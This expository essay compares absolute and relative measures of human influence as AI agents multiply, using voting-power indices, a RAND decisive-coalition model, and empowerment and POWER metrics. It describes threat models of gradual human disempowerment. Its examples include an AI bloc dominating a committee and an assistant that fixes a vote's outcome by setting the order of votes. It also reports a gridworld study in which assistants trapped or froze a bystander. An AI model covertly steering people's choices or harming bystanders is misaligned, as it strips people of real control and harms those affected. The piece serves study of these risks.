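# Absolute and relative measures of human influence as AI agents multiply

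## The question: a smaller share or a smaller capacity

In writing on AI safety, human disempowerment means a loss of human influence over the world to AI systems. Some authors mean a sudden seizure of power, and others mean a slow process in which people hand over work and decisions piece by piece, with each step sensible enough at the time. The slow process becomes easier to picture as AI agents multiply. Agents are AI systems that pursue tasks by themselves, and they may come to own resources, cast votes and make decisions that only people made before.

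There are two ways to measure what happens to people in such a world. An absolute measure records how much people can do or obtain compared with a stated baseline, such as their position twenty years earlier. A relative measure records the human part of a total that includes AI systems, such as a percentage of income, votes or decisions. Its value for all humans together is the human share. When growth is fast, the absolute measure can rise while the relative measure falls, and writers on disempowerment often leave unclear which they mean.

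### A worked example

Suppose a world's output is 100 units. People direct 90 of them, meaning a human decides what to do with each, and AI systems direct 10. Some years later, output is 2,000 units, of which people direct 200 and AI systems 1,800. The human share has fallen from 90% to 10%, while the amount people direct has grown by a factor of about 2.2. Have people lost power?

People gained on the absolute measure. With a 10% share, they break even once output reaches 900, and here it rose to more than twice that. They lost heavily on the relative measure. They used to direct nine units for every one that AI systems directed, and now AI systems direct nine for every one that people do.

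Neither figure is much use until we know what people want the units for. If they want food, medicine and computing, and the richer world makes those cheaply, 200 units will serve them well. If they want a house on one particular stretch of coast, they now bid against parties with nine times their money. If each unit carries a vote, people could once decide any question alone, but now the AI systems can outvote them on every question.

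### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) name both outcomes in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (first released that January as *Gradual Disempowerment*). In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth and abilities but lose share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, people become less able to meet their needs or direct their own lives. The 2,000-unit world appears to involve only relative disempowerment.

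The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment applies to the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, relative disempowerment means that people may be richer than ever while a growing part of production serves someone else's demand. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer afford things they once could. In politics, a relatively disempowered public might enjoy competent government and good services but have little say in choosing them. An absolutely disempowered public would also be less safe or less free than before.

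For culture, the paper offers a comparison with Indigenous cultures that flourish while marginalised. A people may keep its language, ceremonies and art in good health while the schools, broadcasters and courts around it follow another culture's ideas. The comparison is apt, and it also shows that an absolute measure with no stated baseline can indicate either a gain or a loss. Many such communities can do more today than in the worst decades of forced assimilation, and many can do less than before they became a minority in their own lands.

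Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment would be unstable. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human participation. AI that replaces human labour and thinking removes that need, and people's loss of influence in one system then leads to losses in the others, since economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives. They add that human flourishing takes substantial resources in global terms, so a permanent loss of influence could end in extinction or something similar. Their claim that share and capacity are linked in this way is empirical, and someone could accept their definitions while doubting it.

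### Barnett's two scenarios

A dispute from the year before shows the problem with using one word for both outcomes. On 16 April 2024, Chris Leong posted a link on the Effective Altruism Forum to an article in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. In the comments on Leong's post, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, objected that Dung's term "disempowerment" was too vague to distinguish two futures. In one, humans receive under 1% of the world's income but live comfortably by any absolute standard and are "generally treated well". In the other, AI systems keep humans in perpetual poverty and oppression.

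Barnett thought the prosperous future was acceptable and more or less the default outcome of AI, and that the oppressive one was much worse and less likely. He objected to the argument's logic as much as its conclusion. An author can show that something in the broad range called "disempowerment" will probably happen, then let readers react as though that meant the worst outcomes in the range. He called this a motte-and-bailey, which means defending an easy claim and then acting as though one had defended a harder one.

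In reply, Dung agreed that he could have explained the notion more clearly. He said that what he had written fairly straightforwardly fit the oppressive future (mainly perpetual oppression or extinction) and not the prosperous one. He thought both conclusions would be quite significant, with important ethical differences between them. In his view, the ambiguity affects only one premise of his argument, the claim that misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a wide range of goals. Someone who expects AIs to compromise with humans would find the prosperous future much more probable than the oppressive one. Barnett does expect this, because he thinks war usually leaves rational parties worse off than trade does.

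Dung's article defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future. A rich human minority living on 1% of world income might well meet that definition, though Dung says he mostly did not have such a future in mind. A reader who accepts his argument therefore still doesn't know how bad a future to expect.

Barnett's prosperous future also requires a great deal of growth. If the people in the worked example ended with a 1% share instead of 10%, output would have to reach 9,000, ninety times its starting level, for them to direct as much as they did at the beginning. Barnett does expect AI to bring rapid growth, but any claim about how people would fare with a 1% share also depends on the growth rate.

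Later writers use "disempowerment" in different ways. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses it in a relative sense, for a future in which humanity survives with no limit on the quality of life that modest resources can provide, but holds only a tiny part of the resources of the cosmos. Another post, *Human empowerment in an AI society*, applies the word whenever humans or the values they endorse lose causal influence over decisions, infrastructure or the future course of the systems they live in, so it covers both a person's loss of agency and the species' loss of control over its course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a stricter definition, under which people must lose the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Delegation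 alone does not qualify, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

The worked example lacks the detail needed to apply that stricter test. If people direct 10% of output and can still rewrite the terms on which AI systems direct the rest, they have delegated a lot. If they can't, and never will be able to, they have lost something that the 200 units do not replace.

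### Power-to and power-over

Much of the trouble comes from the ambiguity of the word "power". In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) starts from two notions that political theorists distinguish. Power-over is the ability to get another party to do what it otherwise would not. Power-to is the ability to bring things about, or in his wording the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. From these notions and a worry specific to the debate on AI takeover, he derives three forms of human disempowerment.

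Domination is illegitimate power-over. The word "illegitimate" is needed because some power-over harms nobody. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions, with the players' consent and for their good. He stays mostly neutral on what makes power-over illegitimate, but suggests that it counts against a power if its holder can use it without regard to the interests of the people under it. On this definition, a party that could control others dominates them even if it never does so. Bales concentrates on active control because he thinks the case for merely potential control is fairly clear once one grants that AI systems will be very capable, very numerous and in charge of crucial economic and military systems.

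Incapacitation is a loss of power-to, specifically the capacity to build a flourishing life by getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that seem worth doing. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A disenfranchised humanity could not steer civilisation through democratic consultation or through the whims of a single human dictator, so humanity would still count as enfranchised in Bales's sense if a human tyrant replaced its democracies.

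Absolute measures can detect incapacitation, which has not happened in the 2,000-unit world, at least if 200 units still buy what a decent life requires. Relative measures come closer to measuring disenfranchisement, but only roughly, because people with a tenth of output may still have considerable influence if they write the laws, and even nine tenths may give them little if they can't agree on anything. Neither measure is much use for detecting domination. A servant in a rich house may eat better than a free labourer and still depend every day on his employer's mood. Barnett's phrase "generally treated well" raises the same difficulty, since it doesn't specify who treats people well or whether they could stop. He would answer that law and the losses from conflict restrain the stronger party.

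Disenfranchisement is also hard to classify as a loss of share or a loss of capacity. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, describes gradual disenfranchisement as a narrowing of the range of actions through which people can influence the central systems of society. On that description, people lose abilities they once had, and an absolute measure that counted political abilities along with material ones would show the loss. Bales notes in a footnote that disenfranchisement could be analysed as a loss of power-to and power-over at the level of society. So the claim that human capacity grew while the human share fell can be true of what people consume but false of what they can decide, and anyone who makes it should say which capacities they counted.

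### Why AI power does not by itself imply human loss

One tempting argument is that whenever one party gains power, another loses out, so when AI systems gain power, somebody will lose out, plausibly humanity.

Bales shows that the argument depends on changing the meaning of "power" partway through. Power-over, or domination, has a dual nature because nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. Power-to has no such dual nature, since a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients. But the standard reason for expecting AI systems to gain power, the instrumental convergence thesis, concerns power-to. It holds that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will tend to seek them. The premises are therefore that power-over has a dual nature and that AI systems will acquire power-to,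 which together imply nothing about human disempowerment.

The worked example becomes a counterexample once some details are added. Suppose the AI systems' holdings rise from 10 units to 1,800, they spend the units under laws that people write and can repeal, and none of them holds illegitimate power over anyone. The AI systems' power-to has grown enormously, but human power-to has also risen, no one dominates anyone, and people still set the course. The argument is invalid because, in this case, both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

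The opposite mistake is also possible. People who direct 200 units instead of 90 may still be dominated, and they may have no say over where the other 1,800 go. A gain in human power-to is evidence against incapacitation, but we can infer little else from it.

Bales avoids the term "zero-sum" because calling power zero-sum in the strict sense requires measuring each party's gain and loss in a common unit, and it is not obvious that what the winner gains is the same kind of thing as what the loser loses. Influence may lack a common unit, unlike output, which has one by construction. This is a reason to be careful with any single percentage used to describe influence.

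Refuting the short argument does not refute the longer ones. AI systems could gain power-to by taking resources from people, either through theft or because the stock of easily acquired resources is limited. A system that invents a better mining technique may leave everyone with more ore, but one that buys up the accessible deposits does not. Systems could also harm people with their power-to by gaining power over them, steering civilisation, or making the world less hospitable to human life.

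According to Bales, how far this would go depends on the scope of the systems' goals. A system whose goal is to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute needs few resources. A system whose goal is to make money, with no limit on time or amount, always has a use for more, and if it could take nearly everything, it might leave people without the means to live well.

The route through power-over also requires AI systems to be strong enough to control people and yet still have something to gain from human labour or to lose from human resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone, and it might turn out to be empty. He considers the existing arguments for extreme disempowerment speculative and the question unsettled.

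One of Bales's cases sharply separates share from capacity. Suppose humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in it. People on Earth may live better than anyone alive now, but they have no say in nearly everything that happens in the galaxy. Bales classes this as disenfranchisement but hesitates over whether to call it disempowerment. He finds it hard to separate the choice of word from the question of value, since the more undesirable the outcome, the more reasonable it is to describe it as disempowerment.

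## What happens to human votes when AI agents join a decision

We can measure influence over a vote in a common unit, though there may be no such unit for influence over a whole civilisation. A voting rule determines the outcome for every combination of yes and no votes, so we can count how often changing each voter's vote would change the outcome.

A voter's share of the votes is a poor guide to how often that voter decides the outcome. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, give the example of Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of what is now the EU. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. The five larger countries all had even numbers of votes, so their yes votes could never add up to 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would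 have mattered. Luxembourg therefore held about 6% of the votes but had no power. Felsenthal and Machover also recount that Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, exposed the mistake of equating votes with power in a pamphlet soon after the Convention.

### Swing probability

The British scientist Lionel Penrose worked out a better measure in 1946, based on how often the outcome goes a voter's way. Suppose every member of the six-country Council votes by tossing a fair coin, so that all 64 combinations of votes are equally likely. Belgium is then on the winning side in 38 of them, and Luxembourg is on the winning side in 32 by luck alone. To remove the effect of luck, Penrose doubled the probability of being on the winning side and subtracted one. Luxembourg then scores 0, Belgium 3/16, and a dictator 1.

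The same number is the probability that a voter could reverse the outcome by reversing their own vote, which is why it is called the swing probability. The American jurist John Banzhaf developed the idea independently in 1965, and voting theorists often call this number the absolute Banzhaf index.

Felsenthal and Machover express the influence of a vote as a price. In their example, a council is about to vote on a bill that will bring you £1 million if it passes and cost you £1 million if it fails. You know the voting rule but nothing about the members' opinions. The most you should pay to cast one member's vote yourself is that member's swing probability times £1 million, which is £187,500 for Belgium's vote and nothing for Luxembourg's.

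### Nine people and eight AI systems

When nine people decide a question by simple majority, each person can change the result only if the other eight split four to four. Eight votes can fall in 256 ways, and 70 of those are even splits, so each person has a swing probability of 70/256, about 27%.

Now eight AI systems join with one vote each, and a majority takes nine of the 17 votes. If the AI systems vote independently of one another and of the people, a person's vote changes the outcome only when the other 16 members split eight to eight. That happens in 12,870 of 65,536 cases, so the swing probability falls to about 20%.

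Each person's share of the votes fell by 47%, from a ninth to a seventeenth, but their swing probability fell by only 28%. In large committees of independent voters, swing probability is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of members, so a committee four times as large gives each member a quarter of the vote share but about half the swing probability.

If the eight AI systems instead always vote together, a person can change the outcome only when the other eight people all vote against the AI bloc, leaving eight votes on each side. The chance of that is 1/256, about 0.4%. The AI bloc decides the outcome in 510 of the 512 ways the people can vote, all except the two in which all nine people agree. People still hold a majority, nine of the 17 votes, but the price of one person's vote in the £1 million wager drops from about £273,000 to £3,900. Each person is on the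 winning side 50.2% of the time, compared with 50% for a member whose vote never mattered.

The nine people still hold a majority, so if they also voted as one, they would win every time and the AI bloc would be powerless. Yet their individual swing probabilities add up to only 3.5%. Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding up swing probabilities for this reason, since the calculation assumes that voters act independently, and a pact to vote together creates a new voting rule. If the AI bloc gained two more members, even a unanimous human side would lose by nine votes to ten.

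### The relative index

Banzhaf was interested in the ratio of one voter's power to another's. His index, called the relative or normalised Banzhaf index, divides each voter's swing probability by the sum of everyone's swing probabilities, so the results always add up to 1.

Voting theorists keep the two indices apart because the relative one is useful only for comparing voters under the same rule. It doesn't show whether a voter gained or lost influence when the rule or the membership changed. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, the swing probabilities of all ten existing members fell, but Ireland's relative index rose because its swing probability fell less than most.

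In the committee of nine people, the members' swing probabilities add up to 2.46. The total for all members rises to 3.34 when eight independent AI systems join, but falls to 1.03 if the AI systems form a bloc. The relative index divides each member's swing probability by the total, so a higher index can mean a larger share of a smaller total. The table gives the main figures for each version of the committee.

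| Committee | Human share of votes | One person's swing probability | Relative Banzhaf index of all people together | Fewest people on a winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine people | 100% | 27.3% | 100% | 5 |
| Nine people, eight independent AI systems | 52.9% | 19.6% | 52.9% | 1 |
| Nine people, one bloc of eight AI systems | 52.9% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 1 |

The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a rival relative index. They treated a vote as a game in which the winning side divides a prize, and estimated how much each player could expect to get. A member's score is how often it supplies the deciding votes when members join a coalition one at a time in random order. The AI bloc does so unless it joins first or last of the ten voters, so it scores 80% and the people together score 20%. The human share in the same committee is therefore 53% by votes, 20% by expected winnings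 and 3.4% by swings. The chapter *Voting Power* attributes the variety of indices to the several meanings of "power" and "influence".

All of these figures describe a rule and ignore what the voters want. Felsenthal and Machover call this a priori voting power, as opposed to actual voting power. If an AI bloc shared most people's opinions, those people would get what they wanted on nearly every question, but each person's swing probability would still be 0.4%. The coin-tossing assumption also gives odd results in large electorates. It implies that a bloc of 1,000 AI votes among a million people would settle about 68% of referendums, because a million coin tosses land within 500 of an even split that often. Real votes are rarely that close, because people's votes are correlated too. The figures are much more useful for assessing what protection the rule would give people if AI members came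 to disagree with them than for predicting results.

### Copies of one model

AI members that are copies of one model share their training, and if they also get the same instructions and documents, they should often reach the same view and vote together. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated samples from a single model on test questions, where 0 means independent answers and 1 means identical ones. Where a model favours one wrong answer, further samples reinforce it.

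Using different models only partly reduces the correlation between their errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 configurations of AI judges checked product labels, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, with an average correlation of 0.39.

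A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent voters, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of voters and ρ is their average correlation. The nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters, and adding more similar judges would never raise that number above about 2.6. Eight copies of one model would be equivalent to 1.7 independent voters at a correlation of 0.53, and to barely more than one at 0.97.

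Eight copies dilute the human vote more than one or two extra members would. The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, but the copies still cast eight ballots. As their correlation rises, their effective number falls while their control of the committee grows. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) separates effective size from majority outcomes with a simple model in which all agents copy one common vote with some probability and otherwise vote independently. If the eight AI members behave like this, a person's swing probability is a weighted average of the 20% and 0.4% found above, or about 9% at a correlation of 0.53 and 1% at 0.97.

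Even the correlation between votes does not determine each person's swing probability. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites a result by Kaniovski (2010) that votes with the same pairwise correlations can produce majorities of very different accuracy. The committee shows a smaller difference of this kind. At a correlation of one third, the copying model gives each person a swing probability of 13%. In another model, the AI members share a probability of voting yes on each question, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and vote independently given that probability. The correlation is again one third, but the swing probability is 11%.

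These correlations were measured on questions with right answers, so they are only indirect evidence about votes on budgets or laws. Agents that act on instructions from different people might disagree much more. Still, correlations of this size suggest that the table's independent case is optimistic for any committee that includes several copies of one model.

Correlation also affects how far people should trust an AI majority. According to *Odds Law* (2026), when the correlation between members' votes is just 0.1, a thousand-member committee's vote share varies about as much as that of ten independent voters. If some situations mislead every member at once, adding copies cannot correct the error. When eight copies outvote a person, that person has therefore learned little more than if one copy had disagreed, though eight votes to one may feel like a strong reason to give way.

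### The RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at RAND, extend this kind of analysis from committees to institutions in general in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. In the committee of nine, any five people form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions.

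The model's three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition. The nine-person committee illustrates what each can capture. When eight AI systems join, the minimal size rises from five to nine, and the number of minimal coalitions rises to 24,310. Only one of these consists entirely of people, and none consists entirely of AI systems, since there are only eight. If we treat the AI bloc as one voter, only ten minimal coalitions remain. In nine of them the bloc needs one person, and in the other all nine people unite against it.

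Composition is a relative measure when it records the fraction of members who are human, and distribution is relative when it records the share of all decisive coalitions that people could form by themselves. Minimal size is a plain count. It rises from five to nine when the AI systems join, regardless of who gains, so it shows little about people. A more informative count is the fewest people whose agreement a decision requires, which falls from five to one. None of these measures shows what people can achieve outside the decision, so the model is mostly about relative disempowerment, although people also lose capacity when they can no longer settle a question.

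The metrics also depend on what counts as one voter. Felsenthal and Machover allow a voter to be either an individual or a bloc whose members always vote together. An auditor who counts eight copies of an AI agent as eight voters would miss most of the change from the second row of the table to the third.

### Three pathways to lost agency

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI reduces human agency, one of which is "human disenfranchisement", meaning that fewer people hold decision-making roles. (Bales used "disenfranchisement" more broadly, for humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation.) Suppose AI systems replace four of the nine committee members. If the replacements vote independently, the five remaining people keep their swing probability of 27%, while the four who left drop to zero. An average over only the remaining people would not include that loss.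 If the replacements vote as a bloc, the remaining five fall to 1/16, about 6%.

AI enfranchisement happens when AI systems gain decision-making power themselves, which changes the make-up of the groups that can decide an outcome, as in the committee of 17. Whether AI systems ought to have votes is a separate moral question.

AI agenda control requires no AI votes, because the AI shapes which alternatives reach the people who decide. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three, because people would not know about the options an AI had left out.

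The order of votes can matter as much as the list of options. Suppose the nine people must choose between plans A, B and C. From best to worst, three of them rank the plans A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by six votes to three. If people vote for the plan they prefer at each stage, an AI assistant that sets the order of votes can pick the winner. To get A, it puts B against C first and then the winner, B, against A. To get C, it starts with A against B. The assistant has then made the choice, even though every vote is human and every swing probability in the table's first row is unchanged.

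Such cycles need not occur. If one plan would beat every other, the order of votes can't defeat it, but leaving it off the list can. Anyone who computes voting power only from the ballots will miss this kind of influence, so it makes sense that Moon and Boudreaux want tests that detect when AI systems shape the alternatives, as well as when they reduce the number of people in decisive coalitions.

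### The end state and what the model assumes

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, and everyone outside it has a swing probability of zero. If those choices include the voting rule, outsiders cannot regain influence by voting.

By itself, this condition describes concentrated power and does not mention AI. A human dictator satisfies it. So does a council of nine people that must act unanimously, since its only decisive coalition is the whole council, even though no member has lost their say to anyone. To tell whether humans have lost control, one has to know who is in the last coalition.

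Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons why such a state would be hard to reverse. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many decision-making structures would be costly and complicated. The claim of irreversibility depends more on these empirical predictions than on the mathematics. The prediction about skills is plausible for work that people have stopped doing altogether, but weaker for work they still do alongside the AI.

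Any model of this kind assumes that we can identify the deciding group, the alternatives and the people whose agreement settles the matter. This is easy for a parliament but much harder for a market, or for an office where a junior official's summary determines what the minister signs. Formal membership also doesn't guarantee real influence. An official who approves 400 AI recommendations a day may belong to every decisive coalition and still decide almost nothing. The warning signs that Boudreaux lists in the interview address this problem more directly: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making. The model also covers only collective agency, not a person's control over their own life.

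### Minimum human presence

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what each area needs for legitimacy and reversibility. They also suggest that organisations track the composition of coalitions over time and check whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require preserving the necessary expertise and institutions.

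The effect of requiring a minimum number of human votes depends heavily on how the rule is designed. Suppose the committee of 17 can pass a motion only with at least nine votes, including at least five from people. If the AI systems vote as a bloc, each person's swing probability rises from 0.4% to 71/512, or about 14%, which is about half of what it was before the AI systems joined. The bloc's swing probability falls from 99.6% to just under 50%. The bloc can no longer pass a motion against a human majority, but it can still block one unless all nine people support it.

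One could close that gap by requiring five people on the winning side whether a motion passes or fails. But at least five of nine people will always vote the same way, so the human majority would decide every question and the AI votes would be advisory. A weaker rule might let the bloc's side win only if at least three people join it. The AI systems would then decide close questions but could not override a human majority of seven or more. Each person would have a swing probability of 11%, and the bloc 82%.

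None of these requirements would constrain the assistant that set the order of votes on plans A, B and C. That committee is made up entirely of people, so it meets any minimum for human presence.

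## Measuring what a person is able to do

If an AI assistant strikes half the plans off a list before a committee meets, every member's swing probability stays the same. But the members have lost outcomes they could have brought about, and measuring that loss means counting outcomes instead of votes. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, all of them absolute measures, which AI systems affect only by widening or narrowing what a person can do.

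### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, took their measure from information theory. They treat an agent's actions as signals into the world and its later sensations as what comes out at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information that the agent's actions can carry into what it later senses:

*E*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

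Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is the action or sequence of actions, *S*′ is the state the agent senses afterwards, and *p*(*a*) is how often the agent picks each action. The mutual information *I* is how much knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the later state. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

Suppose a person has four buttons, and each always opens a different door. The maximum comes from pressing all four equally often. An observer then has two bits of uncertainty about which door will open, and none after seeing which button was pressed, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits. With eight doors it would be 3 bits, and with two doors 1 bit. In general, a person who can reliably bring about any of *n* outcomes has log₂ *n* bits of empowerment, so the assistant that halves a list of options reduces the empowerment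 of a person choosing alone by one bit.

Empowerment counts outcomes only to the extent that the person controls them. If the four doors open at random whatever the person presses, all four outcomes can still happen, but empowerment is zero. If two buttons each open the right door nine times in ten and the other door the rest of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if they always worked. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the idea, describes it as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly" influence the world. "Perceptibly" excludes effects the agent never senses.

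Empowerment does not measure how much the outcomes matter, so a choice among eight ice creams counts as 3 bits, more than the 1 bit for the power to keep or repeal a law.

### POWER

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, and his colleagues brought goals into the measurement. They call their quantity POWER, in capitals to set it apart from the everyday word. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project he carried out under Turner's mentorship, gives a simplified version:

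POWER = the average, over goals drawn from *D*, of the best reward the agent could get

*D* is a probability distribution over the goals the agent might have. For each goal, we find the action that serves it best, then average the rewards of these actions over *D*.

To compare POWER with empowerment, suppose each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. With *n* outcomes to choose from, the best one is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. Two outcomes give a POWER of 0.67, four give 0.80 and eight give 0.89. Each time the number of outcomes doubles, empowerment rises by the same amount, but POWER rises by less than it did the time before.

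A person with only one possible outcome has no empowerment but still gets a POWER of 0.5, just as Luxembourg was on the winning side half the time without ever deciding anything. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) argues that a measure of power should capture the ability to steer outcomes and exclude this kind of luck. He also avoids any distribution over goals, because critics of Turner's theorems on power-seeking argue that the results depend mostly on which distribution is chosen.

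The choice of distribution can change whether POWER rises or falls. Suppose a person can choose among eight places to live, one of which is their present home. A developer demolishes the home and builds two new places, leaving nine. With the random rewards above, POWER rises slightly, from 0.89 to 0.90. Now suppose that half of the person's possible goals are instead to stay at home, worth 1 if they can and 0 otherwise. POWER then falls from 0.94 to 0.45.

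Oberman explains when measures can disagree in this way. Each measure is based on the set of possible futures that a person can bring about. If one person's set contains all of another's and more, every reasonable measure ranks the two people in the same order. If each set contains futures that the other lacks, the ranking depends on how we weigh those futures. His example is a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere. The same problem arises when we compare a population before and after it grows richer and loses its say in government.

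### POWER when several agents act

When other agents are present, the best reward a person can get depends on what those agents do. Stavrianos therefore holds everyone else's behaviour fixed and defines an agent's POWER as the best reward it could get in response, averaged over its possible goals.

Turner then considers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' total POWER is never less than that constant, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing their own play alone. A gain in POWER for AI systems is therefore not necessarily a loss for people. Turner writes in the comments that he had expected total POWER to be constant and that the theorem surprised him. A second copy of the post has the heading "Conservation of power in constant-sum games", which is accurate only at a Nash equilibrium. Stavrianos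 illustrates the general case with two chess beginners who both have the power to win, because each plays so badly that the other could easily beat them, even though only one of them can win the game.

A coin game shows what this means for absolute and relative measures. A human and an AI system each show heads or tails. The human gets one point if the coins match, and the AI system gets one if they differ, so there is always exactly one point to win.

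| How they play | Human POWER | AI POWER | Total | Human share of POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| The human always shows heads, the AI system tosses its coin | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Both toss their coins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

When the AI system stops being predictable, the human's POWER falls by half, while the AI system's stays at 1 because the human is as easy to beat as before. If the human then learns to choose by coin toss too, the human share recovers from 33% to 50%, even though the human can achieve no more than before. The human share is the same in the top and bottom rows, but human capacity is half as large in the bottom row.

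Absolute and relative measures can therefore change differently even in a game of pure conflict, as long as somebody plays imperfectly. They must move together if everyone plays as well as possible both before and after a change to the game, because the total is then fixed and a person's POWER is their share of it. Since people rarely play perfectly, an AI system could shrink human capacity by getting better at the game, even if the rules and the human's behaviour stay the same. Stavrianos similarly concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them.

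At the other extreme are games in which all players want the same thing. Stavrianos suspects, without proof, that each player's POWER is then as high as possible, but this also requires the players to coordinate. If both players in the coin game win when the coins match, and both toss their coins, each has a POWER of 0.5 and neither can do better alone. If they agreed on heads, each would have a POWER of 1. A follow-up post, *Game-Theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility*, places shared interests and pure conflict at opposite ends of a scale, with POWER becoming scarcer as the players' goals diverge. Relations between people and AI systems would probably fall in between, where both parties can gain, although shared goals alone do not guarantee that they will.

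### Helping one person at another's expense

The losses may fall on only some people. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained simulated assistants to help one person, the user, while another, the bystander, moved around the same gridworld, a floor plan made of squares with walls and movable boxes. Both people earned a reward for reaching a star, though in two of the four layouts they had to touch a key first. They could stand on the star together, so neither person's success got in the way of the other's.

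The assistant did not know what either person wanted. It learned to maximise the user's empowerment, which it estimated by assuming that the user moved at random. The researchers also tried three simpler objectives, such as the number of squares the user could reach. The assistant's abilities differed across the four layouts. In the first it could walk around and push or pull boxes, and in the second it could walk around but only push them. In the third it could move any box from outside the grid, and in the fourth it could also freeze the bystander for four steps.

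The bystander lost empowerment in all four layouts, under all four objectives. In one layout, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway and left it there, which trapped the bystander. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping out of the way. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so more often as training went on, though its objective did not include the bystander.

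Yang and colleagues then generated 110 versions of the push-and-pull layout with the key and star in different places, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, so the assistant could not block it with the box. The team next trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. They did not expect this to solve the problem, but the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only them.

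The figure of 106 out of 110 shows that the location of the goals mattered little. It doesn't show how often this would happen in a real home or hospital, because Yang and colleagues designed the floor plans by hand around a hallway one square wide and started the user boxed into a corner. The experiment does show that an absolute measure can rise for the person an AI system serves and fall for the person next to them, even when their interests do not conflict. Any claim that "people" can do more than before therefore needs some way of combining the results for both people.

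### Combining many people's power

Adding up everyone's bits would let an assistant take a person's last option as long as someone else gained enough. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a total that resists this. They begin with one person's power:

*W* = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of *V*ᶻ

*V* is the probability that the person would achieve a goal if they had it, and the exponent *z* (written ζ in the paper and usually set to 2) gives more weight to goals they can achieve reliably. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits, the same as their empowerment. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each deciding between two different goals, has an even chance at any of the four. With *z* = 2, the sum inside the logarithm is then 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives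 0 bits.

The probabilities, unlike empowerment, allow for human error. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. Their power is then greatest with nine options, at about 1.5 bits. With 100 options, they would choose wrongly so often that their power would be slightly below zero, though their empowerment, the channel capacity of the menu, would be 6.6 bits. An AI system that gives people too many choices could therefore raise their empowerment while making them less able to get what they want.

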